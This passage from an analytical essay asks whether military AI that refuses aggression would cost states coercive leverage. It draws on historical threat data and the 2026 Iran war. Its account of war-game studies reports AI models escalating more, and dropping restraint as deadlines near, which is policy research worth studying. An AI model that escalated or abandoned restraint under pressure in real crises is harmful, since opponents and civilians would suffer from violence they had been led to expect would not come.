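It is also uncertain whether the deadlines caused the change, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios, some with much higher stakes. In one, the players were told that whichever side hesitated faced annihilation. In another, they were told that defeat would mean the end of their government and that they must consider "all options". Payne concedes that the design can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the scenarios, but thinks the deadlines are the better explanation because the models behaved consistently across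 scenarios.

Either explanation gives reason to doubt that a model's general good behavior will provide an anti-aggression constraint. An ultimatum combines a deadline with high stakes. Restraint that fails as the deadline approaches neither reliably prevents aggression nor reassures the target. The opponents in these games fared worst because they had learned to rely on restraint that then disappeared.

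Payne's study covers only 21 games, and Payne does not claim statistical confidence for every finding. Models may also be poor stand-ins for governments. According to Payne's summary, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

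### The Greenland game

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) simulated an ongoing dispute. President Trump had said that the United States would get Greenland "one way or the other" and had not ruled out force against Denmark, a NATO ally. In the simulation, eight AI models played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds, choosing each time from eight actions such as a bilateral offer, an appeal to an institution, a military move or a concession. Four models came from American developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three from Chinese developers (Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM-5.1) and one from a European developer (Mistral Large 3). Several of the developers have since released newer models.

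The models made escalatory choices 10.7% of the time with a neutral prompt in English, and 28.6% of the time when the prompt presented American coercion as a real possibility. All eight models escalated more with the second prompt, though Claude Opus 4.7 changed very little and Kimi K2.6 the most.

"Escalation" here includes military moves, economic pressure, aggressive public statements and threats to leave an alliance. The figure covers all six players, so it would rise if the Danish government answered an American threat with angry words. The result shows that talk of coercion made the whole group more hostile, but not that the model playing the United States became two or three times as willing to attack.

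In the version that stressed Greenland's right to self-determination and the fundamental rules of international law, the escalation rate was 10.9%. This was much lower than in the games primed for coercion, but no lower than with a neutral prompt. Adl and Williams nevertheless take it as evidence that legal language strongly reduces escalation.

The coercion achieved little. The United States acquired Greenland peacefully in only 1.9% of the games the researchers considered clean, and three of the eight models accounted for all of these cases. DeepSeek V3.2 succeeded most often, by dealing with Denmark throughout. Prompts about coercion halved the chance of a peaceful outcome. These results fit Schelling's point that a threat needs a bargain both sides can accept, although they may also reflect what the models had read about Greenland.

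The data are seriously flawed because the archive mixes real model calls with output from a program that only imitated them. None of the games in Danish or Chinese was clearly real, so Adl and Williams base their main conclusions on the English ones. But judging by the paper's totals, the English sample still includes 317 imitation games out of 2,572, about 12%, and another 70 of uncertain origin. These are probably too few to produce the jump from 10.7% to 28.6%, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

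### Playing an aggressor and refusing to be one

One state was always the aggressor in Payne's games, and all three models played the part. In one game Claude wrote, "My role as aggressor means I must press my advantage decisively now." This does not show that the same model would help with a real invasion, because these experiments measured how models behave once they have accepted a role, not whether they would refuse a request. A war game harms nobody, and armies use war games to prepare for defence, so a well-designed constraint should allow a model to play the attacker.

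Current models refuse some government work. Claude, for example, has refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But a high refusal rate on military requests would not mean that a model specifically refuses aggression. It might refuse because a request mentions weapons or casualties, and it would then refuse the country under attack as readily as its attacker.

A direct test would hold the military task fixed and change only the facts that make it lawful or unlawful. The model might receive the same shipping schedule and list of targets twice, once to seize a neighbour's island and once to recover it from an invader. Testers could count how often it helped with the seizure and how often it refused to help with the recovery. They would also need to repeat the test with a deadline approaching and defeat near, because GPT-5.2 stopped showing restraint under those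 conditions.

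## How often compellent threats have worked

The objection from lost leverage starts from the claim that states win concessions because others fear they will use force. The historical record gives a rough idea of how often that happens, which experiments with invented crises can't establish. In that record, open threats have failed more often than they have succeeded, and powerful states have done worse with them than weak states have.

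### Counting 210 threats

Sechser built his dataset because the conflict datasets most scholars used didn't separate threats from other hostile acts. One lists 1,881 military disputes between 1918 and 2001, but only 124 seem to match a compellent threat in his data. Many of the others are incidents, such as airspace violations or shots between border guards, in which neither government demanded anything.

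For an episode to count, the challenger (the state making the threat) had to seek a material change, state its demand explicitly and threaten military action, either in words or through manoeuvres that accompanied the demand. Sechser left out demands that a state only hinted at, and threats against rebels or terrorists. Each episode has one target but may include several demands. The Soviet threat to Britain and France over Suez in 1956 therefore counts as two episodes, while a long list of Japanese demands on China in 1936 counts as one, because Japan backed them all with a single threat. The 210 episodes average about two and a half a year.

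Sechser then recorded whether the target complied fully, partly or not at all. A separate variable records whether the challenger took by force what the target had refused to give. The demand that Iraq leave Kuwait therefore counts as a failed threat, even though the coalition won. A threat also does not count as a success if the target gives way later for another reason. Iran released its American embassy hostages in 1981, but by then the American threat of force had faded, so he does not count the threat as a success.

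Targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4%. The rate varied widely with the circumstances:

| | Success rate if yes | Success rate if no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the challenger spend more on its military than the target? | 36.2% (59 of 163) | 59.6% (28 of 47) |
| Did only the challenger have nuclear weapons? | 18.2% (6 of 33) | 45.8% (81 of 177) |
| Did the challenger make a show of force? | 50.0% (81 of 162) | 12.5% (6 of 48) |
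| Was the challenger a democracy? | 40.0% (26 of 65) | 42.1% (61 of 145) |

The first two rows are very different from what we would expect if military power produced concessions in any simple way. However, Sechser warns that these raw comparisons don't account for other differences between the cases. He also acknowledges that Beardsley and Asal (2009) found that states with a nuclear advantage tend to win crises. But a state can win a crisis without making a compellent threat, so the two studies measured different things.

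The row on shows of force is the most relevant to an anti-aggression constraint. In 81 of the 87 successes, the challenger mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres. This doesn't prove that the shows of force persuaded anyone, because a government willing to mount one may simply care more about the outcome. Still, words alone seldom worked. If a target knew that the AI behind a show of force would refuse to attack, the target might take it little more seriously than words.

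### Why stronger states fail more often

Sechser argues in *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* that stronger states are tempted to demand more. In his model, two states dispute something they value equally, say at 100. The coercer demands a share, and if the target refuses, they fight a war in which the winner takes everything and both sides suffer losses. A target that has an even chance of winning and would suffer losses worth 10 can expect to end the war with 40, so it should concede anything up to 60.

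A coercer that knew all this would demand exactly 60 and always succeed. A stronger coercer would demand more and still always succeed, so greater power would increase the concession but not the success rate.

Real coercers don't know how much a war would hurt the target. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the target is tough, meaning that war would cost it half as much as it would cost a softer target. Here are invented numbers for two coercers:

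| | Weaker coercer | Stronger coercer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning a war | 50% | 60% |
| Cost of war to the coercer | 20 | 10 |
| Cost of war to a tough target | 10 | 15 |
| Cost of war to a softer target | 20 | 30 |
| Safe demand, which either target would accept | 60 | 75 |
| Risky demand, which only the softer target would accept | 70 | 90 |
| Average result of the risky demand, including wars | 58 | 78 |

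The weaker coercer does better with the safe demand (60 versus 58), so its threats never fail. The stronger coercer gets more by making the risky demand (78 versus 75), even though its threats then fail 30% of the time. Anyone who looked only at success rates would conclude that the weaker coercer had more leverage.

Threats are even more likely to fail when further demands might follow. A less resolute target may refuse a demand it would otherwise have accepted, because refusing makes it look tough and so reduces what the coercer will demand next time. *Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that the coercer can make up for this by demanding less or offering something in return, but that powerful states tend to underestimate how much their targets worry about their reputations. Pauly's assurance dilemma offers another reason why power can make threats less effective, which is that a strong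 state's promise to stop is harder to believe.

Sechser's main example is the Soviet Union's attempt to coerce Finland in autumn 1939. Stalin feared a German attack on Leningrad and wanted a naval base on the Finnish coast, several islands and a new border. His negotiators tried to discover Finland's limits by pointing at a map and asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" The Finns saw what they were doing and did not cooperate. Stalin, confident that Finland would not dare to fight, moderated his demands only a little.

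The Soviet Union invaded on 30 November. More than three months of fighting killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and Finland then gave up more land than Stalin had first demanded. If the Red Army had depended on AI that refused aggression, Stalin would have lost the land he took by force, but no gains from his threat, because it had already failed.

Other scholars also blame the size of the demands. Haun (2015), in *Coercion, Survival, and War*, points out that the United States should in theory choose coercion only when it expects the target to give in, so coercion should always succeed. Haun attributes the failures to policymakers who mismatch demands and threats. According to Sechser's summary of the book, Washington often demands regime change or valuable home territory, which few governments will concede without a fight.

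### American threats and nuclear threats

Pauly collects three success rates for American threats, all lower than Sechser's overall figure. The lowest, 18%, comes from Blechman and Kaplan's *Force without War* (1978), a study of how the United States used its armed forces as a political instrument. George and Simons's *The Limits of Coercive Diplomacy* (1994) gives 29%, and a 2003 chapter by Robert Art gives 31%. The last two concern "coercive diplomacy", a term George coined to cover offers as well as threats, so some of the successes they count may owe as much to the offer as to the threat.

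These figures are less independent than they look. Pauly's figure of about a third for strong states in general is Sechser's 36.2% from the table above. Pauly also cites Alexander Downes's average of 35% across the major studies, but those studies draw on many of the same famous crises, so their results will tend to be similar.

In *It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart* (2016), the political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain examined every international crisis from 1945 to 2007 in which the United States took part. Targets gave way to 55% of American compellent threats during the Cold War but only 25% afterwards. The United States carried out every compellent threat that a target defied, so it had not been bluffing.

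Her explanation is that war now demands too little sacrifice from the United States. It fights with volunteers, contractors, drones and allies, and pays with borrowed money. A threat that is so easy to carry out doesn't show that Washington cares enough to keep fighting if the first strikes fail. In 2003 Saddam Hussein believed that the Americans would attack, but doubted that they would do what was needed to overthrow him.

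Pfundstein Chamberlain's argument is almost the reverse of Sterbenz and Trager's prediction that cheaper weapons will make threats easier to believe. If her argument is right, military AI that obeyed every order might add little leverage, and a state that did without it would give up less than the objection assumes.

The evidence for the decline is thin, however. Sechser, in *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, points out that it rests on 19 threats, eleven during the Cold War and eight afterwards. A difference this large would appear by chance about one time in five even if nothing had changed. He also disputes three of the six Cold War successes:

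- In May 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly made a secret nuclear threat that brought China to terms in the Korean War. There is no evidence that the threat ever reached Beijing, and China made no concession that it had not already agreed to.
- In 1970, the United States sent warships to the Mediterranean after Syrian tanks entered Jordan. Sechser says that the ships were there to deter the Soviet Union, and that mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks.
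- In December 1972, American aircraft bombed Hanoi and Haiphong, and North Vietnam signed a peace agreement soon afterwards. It had accepted nearly identical terms three months earlier. The United States had also carried out its threat by then, so the threat alone had not worked.

Without these three, the Cold War success rate falls to 27%, nearly the same as the later 25%. The three cases are too ambiguous to support the idea that American threats worked especially well during the Cold War, though Sechser doesn't call them clear failures.

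He also finds the theory odd, because if fighting is cheap, a target has no obvious reason to expect the United States to stop. His answer is that bombing is cheap but long ground wars are still very expensive, and targets know it. In 2011, for example, President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, so Qaddafi could tell that the United States did not plan a ground war. By this reasoning, AI that made it cheap to occupy a country could give its owner leverage that drones have not. That would strengthen the objection, though mostly for threats that are also the hardest to justify in law.

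Explicit nuclear threats have been much rarer than the debate about them suggests. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser find only ten compellent threats since 1945. Three of them (30%) plausibly succeeded: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962, and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. Reclassifying one case would change the success rate by ten percentage points.

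Sechser's 18.2% success rate covers every compellent threat by a nuclear state against a non-nuclear one, whether or not anyone mentioned nuclear weapons. He thinks only one of the six successes, the Soviet threat to France over Suez, can plausibly be said to have invoked them.

### Taking land without a threat

The political scientist Dan Altman argued in a 2017 article, *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion*, that states have gained territory far more often by seizing it than by using threats to make its owner cede it. Altman's latest book, *Taking Territory*, updates the argument. According to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), large conquests have become less common since 1945, but small ones have persisted. Before 1945, states often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war over it.

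Sechser's figures leave out these seizures. If Altman is right, the state in the earlier example would be more likely to land on its neighbour's island at night than to send an ultimatum, so the constraint would matter more for preventing conquest than for limiting threats. But a small landing is also the kind of operation human crews could most easily carry out without AI.

### What the success rates leave out

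Open threats are an unrepresentative sample of the cases in which power affects what states do. Downes and Glaser explain that a government that expects to lose a confrontation will often concede before it starts, and one that sees little chance of success will often not make the demand. The governments that remain in a crisis as it escalates tend to be fairly well matched in strength and determination. The data therefore include a strong state's hardest cases but may omit its easiest gains.

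Downes and Glaser argue that this pattern can break when a target learns of a nuclear weapon only after entering the conflict, as Japan did in 1945. Because the target could not have taken the weapon into account earlier, a large nuclear advantage should make it more likely to give in.

The effect of selection is hard to measure. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear states do badly because they make threats only when the stakes are highest, and found no sign of this. Downes and Glaser note that critics have questioned how the stakes were measured, and that Sechser and Fuhrmann did not apply the test to their case studies of actual nuclear threats.

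Unspoken threats are also missing from the data. Sechser thinks this matters less for compellence than for deterrence, because it is hard to hint at a demand for a specific action. His argument is persuasive for a demand such as "hand over the island", but less so for vaguer deference, such as a small country changing its trade policy because it knows what its large neighbour would like. Hints that the target ignored also go unrecorded, so counting unspoken threats would not necessarily raise the success rate.

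Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure. An earlier dataset by Petersen (1986) counted every war between states as a failed compellent threat. It therefore included the surprise attack on Israel in 1973, although Egypt and Syria had made no compellent demand first. If Sechser's headline figure errs, it understates success, because it counts only full compliance. If a state demanded three islands and got two, its threat would count as a failure.

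For comparison, Sechser cites studies in which deterrent threats on behalf of other states succeeded 59% and 50% of the time. Because different circumstances prompt the two kinds of threat, he treats the lower success rate of compellent threats as tentative support for the view that compellence is harder than deterrence.

A threat with a one-in-three chance of success can still be worth making. In the earlier example, a state values an island at 30 and would lose 13 on balance by fighting for it. If a third of such threats succeed and the state can back down from the rest without losing anything, each threat is worth 10 on average. If it has to fight whenever the target refuses, as the United States did in Pfundstein Chamberlain's cases, each threat is worth only about 1.3. The value of the leverage depends heavily on what happens after a refusal, as well as on the success rate.

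The raw counts are in some ways more informative than the percentages. Eighty-seven successes in 84 years is about one a year for the whole world. The United States appears as a challenger only 21 times. Pfundstein Chamberlain's percentages imply eight American successes between 1945 and 2007, or five if Sechser is right about the three doubtful ones. If leverage consisted only of open threats that worked, even a great power would have little to lose. Critics of the constraint would do better to emphasise the influence a state has before it makes any threat, but nobody has a good count of that.

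### The successes that a constraint would have blocked

Only some of these successes depended on a threat of aggression. Sechser did not record legality, and nobody appears to have sorted the 87 successes by it, but his examples give some idea of the range.

Compellent threats from the 1930s are the easiest to judge, at least by the rules of the later UN Charter. In 1938 Germany demanded that Austria appoint particular people to key cabinet posts, and threatened Czechoslovakia until it gave up its border regions. Japan demanded the resignations of Chinese mayors and provincial leaders. The Baltic states accepted Soviet bases in 1939 and lost their independence the following year. A constrained system would have refused to carry out any of the threatened attacks. But governments bent on conquest would hardly have installed one, so we can learn little from these cases about what a more law-abiding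 state would lose.

The cases from the early 1920s are less clear. Britain and France repeatedly threatened Germany to make it pay reparations under the peace treaty. The UN Charter would prohibit using force to collect a debt, even a valid one. Turkey threatened British, French and Italian forces to make them leave land that it claimed. The legality of such a demand today would depend on whose land it is and how the troops got there.

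The six successes by nuclear states against non-nuclear ones are few enough to examine individually. This is a rough sorting by the Charter's rules:

| Threat that succeeded | Would the force have been lawful? |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union against France, 1956, to stop the attack on Egypt | Yes, if Egypt had asked for help and the force was proportionate |
| United States against the Dominican Republic, 1961, to remove the Trujillo regime | Almost certainly not |
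| Soviet Union against Czechoslovakia, 1968 | No |
| United States against Haiti, 1994 | Yes, because the Security Council had authorised it |
| United States against Yugoslavia, 1990s | Disputed, if the threat concerned Kosovo |
| United States against Iraq, 1990s | Disputed |

The constraint would have blocked two of these threats and allowed one. Whether it would have blocked the other three depends on the details or on whose reading of the law the designers chose. Over Kosovo, the Security Council had made demands of Yugoslavia but had not authorised force, so NATO governments relied on other arguments, such as the need to prevent a humanitarian disaster. Over Iraq, the United States argued that the Council's 1990 authorisation of force still applied years after Kuwait was freed, but other governments disagreed.

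Six cases are too few to support an estimate for all 87, and these six are not typical, since most successful challengers had no nuclear advantage. They do show how much a system's support for a threat would depend on its reading of the law. A system that accepted Washington's view that its own actions were legal would have supported all three American threats of the 1990s, but a stricter one might have supported only the threat against Haiti.

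## The 2026 Iran war as a case of attempted compellence

Sechser's list of threats ends in 2001. The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a newer test of compellence, and American planners reportedly used a leading AI model in it. The war has not ended, so any conclusion about it is provisional.

### Threats, strikes and a short-lived deal

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Trump withdrew the United States from that agreement in 2018, and Iran stepped up its uranium enrichment again. In February 2026 Oman was mediating indirect talks between the two governments. Trump wanted Iran to stop enriching uranium and never to have nuclear weapons, while his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, also kept raising the issue of Iran's ballistic missiles. Vinjamuri, in *In Iran,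 Trump Abandons a US Strategy of Coercive Diplomacy*, notes that the United States backed these demands with its largest military build-up in the region in decades.

Ghosh writes in *For Iran, Trump’s Threats Are Credible. His Promises Are Not* that Iran offered to cap enrichment below the level the 2015 agreement had allowed. A round of talks in Geneva ended on 26 February without a deal, and the next day Trump said he had made no final decision about using force. On 28 February, American and Israeli aircraft struck targets across Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials. Trump called on Iranians to overthrow their government.

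Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and the Gulf states. It also restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil and natural gas trade in peacetime. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire in April, but talks on a settlement failed, and the United States blockaded Iranian ports to make Iran reopen the strait.

On 17 June the two governments signed a fourteen-point memorandum. *Why Deterrence and Compellence Failed Against Iran*, an analysis from the Brazilian think tank CEBRI, summarises its terms. The United States would lift the blockade, grant waivers for Iranian oil exports, release frozen assets and, with Gulf states, back a $300 billion reconstruction and development package. Iran would reopen the strait. The two sides gave themselves 60 days to negotiate a full settlement and left the nuclear programme and the enriched uranium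 to those talks.

The deal collapsed within weeks. Iran restricted shipping again, both sides resumed strikes, and Trump declared the ceasefire over. The United States restored the blockade on 14 July, citing Iran's attacks on ships, and Tehran threatened to halt all energy exports from the Middle East, as Arab News' *Tehran threatens to halt all Mideast energy exports* (2026) reported.

At the start of August Trump threatened heavy bombing and then called it off, citing appeals from regional powers and from Tehran. Iran then denied negotiating with the United States and said it was talking only to Oman. Trump responded on 3 August that the blockade would continue until there was a "Deal, or Total surrender", according to an AFP report in Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Warns Iran* (2026). A day later he called the talks Iran's "last chance" before "decapitation", in the words of a headline by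 Hilotin, Vasundharadevi and colleagues. No renewed decapitation campaign followed. By the end of the month he had rejected a return to the strait deal and turned to economic pressure.

Negotiators tried again in New York in September. In October Iran ruled out handing over its nuclear material, and the United States sent a third aircraft carrier. On 22 November Trump said he was inclined to resume major strikes after the New Year if talks failed (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump threatens new Iran strikes in 2027 if nuclear talks fail*). On 1 December he said he no longer wanted an agreement. Three days later he said the United States was "waiting" for Iran, but The Jerusalem Post pointed out that he did not say what he wanted Iran to do.

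Both blockades are still causing harm. Iran's annual inflation reached nearly 89% in October, and food inflation was above 112%, according to an Al Jazeera report in the Dominican Republic Post's *Iran threatens Gulf oil exports* (2026). Iran still keeps most vessels out of the strait. It attacked ships a record 35 times in October and 21 times in November. Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, its chief negotiator, has threatened to stop all Gulf oil exports unless the American blockade ends.

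### Sorting the demands

| Demand | Kind | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **United States:** stop enrichment and give up enriched uranium | Compellent | Iran offered a lower cap in February, but has made no lasting concession |
| **United States:** limit missiles and support for armed groups abroad | Compellent | Absent from the June memorandum |
| **United States:** don't retaliate or close the strait | Deterrent | Iran retaliated on 28 February and then restricted the strait |
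| **United States:** reopen the strait | Compellent | Iran complied briefly in June |
| **Iran:** lift the blockade | Compellent | The United States complied from June until 14 July |
| **Iran:** release assets and pay compensation | Compellent | The memorandum promised assets and reconstruction money, then collapsed |
| **Iran:** don't attack again | Deterrent | American strikes resumed in July, and Trump has threatened more |

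Before Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, the United States only had to deter it from doing so. Afterward, the United States had to compel Iran to reopen the strait, much as it had to compel the Soviet Union to remove its missiles from Cuba in 1962 after failing to deter their deployment. Much of what the United States has demanded since April would therefore restore something it had before it attacked.

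Iran has had the same difficulty compelling the United States. Its restrictions on shipping pushed the price of oil from $60–70 a barrel to peaks near $140, which hurt American voters and dozens of countries that had no part in the war. That pressure probably helped Iran get good terms in June, but it has not ended the American blockade. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026), which carries Reuters reporting from the September talks, describes an exchange in which Iran would let ships through and the United States would lift its blockade. Neither side wanted to give up its leverage first.

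Some American aims were never demands. The State Department listed destroying Iran's missiles, missile production and navy as objectives of the campaign. This is brute force, since Iran did not have to agree to any of it. Trump says that American forces have hit more than 13,000 targets and destroyed about 90% of Iran's arms factories. But according to figures from the *Wall Street Journal*, Iran still has about 1,500 ballistic missiles and can make around 50 more each month.

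By Sechser's rules, the threat before 28 February would count as a failure, because Iran did not fully comply and the United States went to war. He would leave out most later threats because the two states were already fighting.

### Why so much force won so few concessions

In *Destruction is Not Strategy* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), Yilma Makonnen, a graduate student in security studies, finds four failures of coercion in the war: the demands kept changing, the opening strikes used up the intermediate threats, the killing of Iran's leaders damaged the institutions needed to accept and enforce a bargain, and the planners did not distinguish enough between deterring Iran and making it submit in public.

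The evidence is strongest for the changing demands. At different times the United States demanded limits on enrichment, no enrichment, fewer missiles, an end to Iran's support for armed groups, and a new government. Iran could not know which concessions would stop the bombing, and no government can survive complying with a demand for its own overthrow.

Makonnen argues, less convincingly, that after such a violent opening the United States could threaten little except destruction too extreme to be believable. But in April it found an intermediate measure, the blockade, which it could lift and restore as it liked.

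The evidence on Iran's leadership is mixed. An American official complained in April that Iranian negotiators had agreed to an outline and then found that the Revolutionary Guards would not accept it. Yet Iran quickly replaced Khamenei with his son, its security forces held together, and it signed a memorandum in June.

Makonnen's last point, that complying in public is humiliating, fits the August dispute over whether talks were taking place. Trump said that Iran had asked for talks, and that some would say "beg". A government trying to concede quietly would have had good reason to deny it.

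Lance Gordon, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, argued in *Iran in the Box* (Small Wars Journal, 30 March 2026) that the campaign followed a single coercive design with six instruments: strikes on leaders, strikes on missiles and drones, attacks on Iran's allies, pressure on its oil revenue, proof that the attackers could reach anywhere in Iran, and the continued ability to strike again. The aim, in his view, was to keep Iran weak and exposed for years, as sanctions, inspections and no-fly zones had kept Iraq after 1991.

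If Gordon is right, the lack of concessions matters less, because a state can contain a weakened enemy without its consent. The blockade and sanctions fit his account, but the June memorandum fits it badly, since it would have sent Iran large sums without limiting its missiles. Gordon infers the campaign's design from the pattern of strikes, but almost any strikes on an enemy's forces, leaders and economy would fit that pattern. He acknowledged at the time that the campaign had not removed Iran's ability to rebuild or to disrupt shipping.

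Ghosh thinks that Iran believed Trump's threats but not his promises. After the February strikes, nobody in Tehran could doubt that he would use force. But he had abandoned the 2015 agreement while inspectors were certifying that Iran was complying, and then attacked during negotiations. Ghosh draws on Pauly's assurance dilemma to argue that a reputation for being willing to do anything makes threats more believable and promises worthless.

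Iran signed a deal in June, so distrust did not rule out every agreement. Each side made concessions it could withdraw if the other cheated, and both soon withdrew them. Giving up enriched uranium is different, because Iran could not quickly replace it if the bombing resumed. Ghosh's argument explains the deadlock over the nuclear programme much better than it explains the on-and-off bargaining over the strait. Trump has said he wants a deal that would bind Iran under later American presidents, but Iran learned from his own withdrawal in 2018 not to expect such lasting commitments from Washington.

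### The dispute over legality

The United States told the Security Council on 10 March that it was defending itself and, collectively, Israel. The State Department's Legal Adviser gave the full argument on 21 April, in a statement reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). It has three main steps:

1. Iran and groups it backed had attacked American forces for years, with well over 100 attacks in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024, and Iran had fired missiles at Israel in April and October 2024. An armed conflict was therefore under way well before 2026.
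2. The ceasefire after the strikes of June 2025 only paused that conflict, because all sides went on planning for more fighting.
3. A state in an ongoing conflict doesn't have to show before each new operation that an attack is imminent, or reassess whether force is necessary and proportionate.

The statement expressly does not rely on a claim that an Iranian attack was imminent. A footnote adds that a state cannot reasonably be required to wait until a hostile government has a nuclear missile ready to launch.

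Critics writing for the law site Just Security called the statement "legally unpersuasive and analytically confused". Another Just Security article argues that there were no hostilities between the United States and Iran just before 28 February, so the strikes were a new use of force that needed its own justification. It cites Hegseth's June 2025 statement that the earlier American attack had brought "a cease-fire agreement and the end of the 12-day war", and the new notifications that the government sent to Congress and the Security Council in 2026. The Legal Adviser answers that the United States routinely sends such letters during ongoing conflicts.

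The critics have the better argument. If eight months of ceasefire and negotiation do not end a conflict, Article 51 would hardly stop two hostile states with a history of clashes from attacking each other whenever they liked.

Five experts told Middle East Eye that Iran had a right to defend itself after the strikes. But on 11 March the Security Council condemned Iran's attacks on the Gulf states and Jordan, by 13 votes to none with two abstentions. *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, presents the restrictions in the strait as part of a defensive response, though a right to resist the United States and Israel would not obviously extend to attacking other countries' tankers.

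Britain took a position in between. The prime minister told Parliament on 2 March that Britain had deliberately stayed out of the first strikes (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A day earlier, he had agreed to let American forces use British bases. The government's published legal position relied on the defence of allies under Article 51. *UK Government's legal position on UK's involvement in the Iran crisis* notes that it did not expressly address whether the original American and Israeli attack was lawful.

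### What AI did in the campaign

Little is reliably known about how the US military used AI in the war. *America's First War in Age of LLMs Exposes Myth of AI Alignment* (Salvaggio, 2026) relays two newspaper reports from the war's first week. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that military officials turned to Claude for targeting advice within hours after Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The *Washington Post* reported that Claude and Maven, a system from the software company Palantir, worked together with US military data and turned "weeks-long battle planning into real-time operations".

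These reports suggest that AI sped up planning, but they do not establish how many targets it proposed, how carefully people checked them, or whether the campaign could have gone ahead without it. Neither of the limits Anthropic was defending that week would have stopped Claude from helping people plan these strikes.

### If the AI had refused aggression

The following reasoning is untested and concerns an imagined case in which an anti-aggression constraint made the American planning system refuse to plan or carry out aggression.

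The first step is to work out what the system would have declined. That depends on whose law it applied:

| Action | American reading | Modelled on British conduct | Critics' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes of 28 February | Help | Decline | Decline |
| Shooting down missiles aimed at Gulf cities | Help | Help | Help |
| Striking the launchers that fired them | Help | Help | Uncertain |
| Escorting merchant ships | Help | Help | Help |
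| Blockading Iranian ports | Help | Uncertain | Probably decline |
| The heavy bombing threatened in August | Help | Probably decline | Decline |

The constraint would have changed nothing under the American reading, because a system that treated the conflict as ongoing would have had no new act of aggression to refuse, in February or later.

A military AI that refuses aggression would have refused the opening attack, if the critics' reading is right. Iran's launchers are harder to classify, because Iran may have been entitled to fire at American bases but not at a neighbour's airports, and the same launcher could do both. The General Assembly's definition of aggression includes blockading ports. The United States could argue in July that it was responding to attacks on shipping, but closing every Iranian port goes well beyond protecting ships.

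The British approach shows how hard it is to help with only part of a war. Human Rights Watch (2026) wrote to the attorney general on 23 March to ask what safeguards ensured that American strikes from British bases respected international law. Its concern was how the United States fought, not whether it should have gone to war, but a constrained AI would have a similar difficulty, since a list of launchers compiled to protect Kuwait could also be used in a wider bombing campaign.

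Timing would have made the judgement harder. The United States sent its letter to the Security Council ten days after the attack and did not present its full legal argument until almost two months after the attack. On 27 February the system would have had only the information its operators gave it. They would presumably have said that the operation was lawful, and a system designed to defer to them would have gone ahead.

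If the system had applied the critics' reading and Iran had known it, the threat behind the February talks would have been weaker, and Iran might not have offered to cap its enrichment. That would have been a real loss of leverage, though it is impossible to tell how much of the offer came from fear of an attack and how much from sanctions and a collapsing currency.

If military AI had refused to take part, the United States would probably have lost a moderate amount of leverage, because it could still have attacked. Human staffs planned the much larger campaign of 1991. Without AI, planning might again have taken weeks and the strikes might have come more slowly, but Iran would hardly have felt safe. The fast, large-scale bombing was the part of the war most likely to have depended on AI. The clearest concession, the brief reopening of the strait, came only after two months of naval blockade,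 which depends mostly on ships and crews.

The United States would still have had sanctions, air defence, naval escorts and the threat to respond to an Iranian attack. Israel, which had started the June 2025 war on its own, might have attacked Iran again without American help. If it had not, Iran would probably have had no reason to close the strait, and the United States would not have needed leverage to reopen it.

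A known refusal might also have made some American promises easier to believe. Iran's negotiators would have had some reason to think that American aircraft would not attack during the talks. But the refusal would not have stopped Trump from leaving the 2015 agreement, which he did without using force, or protected Iran from an Israeli strike.

The government might also have removed the constraint. Salvaggio reports that the administration had already threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private industry, to make Anthropic comply. A government willing to make that threat over two narrow restrictions would have been very unlikely to accept a refusal to plan a war it had decided to fight.

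If Iran's forces had relied on AI with the same constraint, it would, on most readings of the law, have helped them shoot down American and Israeli aircraft but refused to attack neutral tankers or Gulf oil terminals. Iran gets most of its leverage from those attacks, and it can carry them out with mines, cheap drones and human crews.

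## Whether the lost leverage is a strategic disadvantage

Critics of an anti-aggression constraint can point to two crises in which Western governments used or threatened force without the Security Council's authority and got a worthwhile result. In 1999 a NATO bombing campaign got Serbian forces out of Kosovo, where they had driven hundreds of thousands of people from their homes. In 2013 an American threat to bomb Syria came shortly before Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons. A system built to follow a strict reading of the UN Charter would probably have refused to help with bombing in either case.

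### Kosovo in 1999

Kosovo was a province of Serbia with a large ethnic Albanian majority. Early in 1999, NATO told Slobodan Milosevic, the president of Yugoslavia, to accept the Rambouillet Agreement or face bombing. The agreement would have severely limited Serbia's army and police in the province and brought in a NATO-led force. Serbs also believed it would lead to a referendum, which the Albanians were sure to win. Milosevic refused, and the bombing began on 24 March.

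The threat had therefore failed. In *The Conflict Over Kosovo*, a study for the US Air Force, Hosmer (2001) concludes that Milosevic expected the bombing to be limited and feared that signing without a fight would cost him power. His forces pushed about 700,000 refugees into Macedonia and Albania. He expected this disaster to make the bombing look counterproductive and lead NATO to stop, but NATO hardened its terms.

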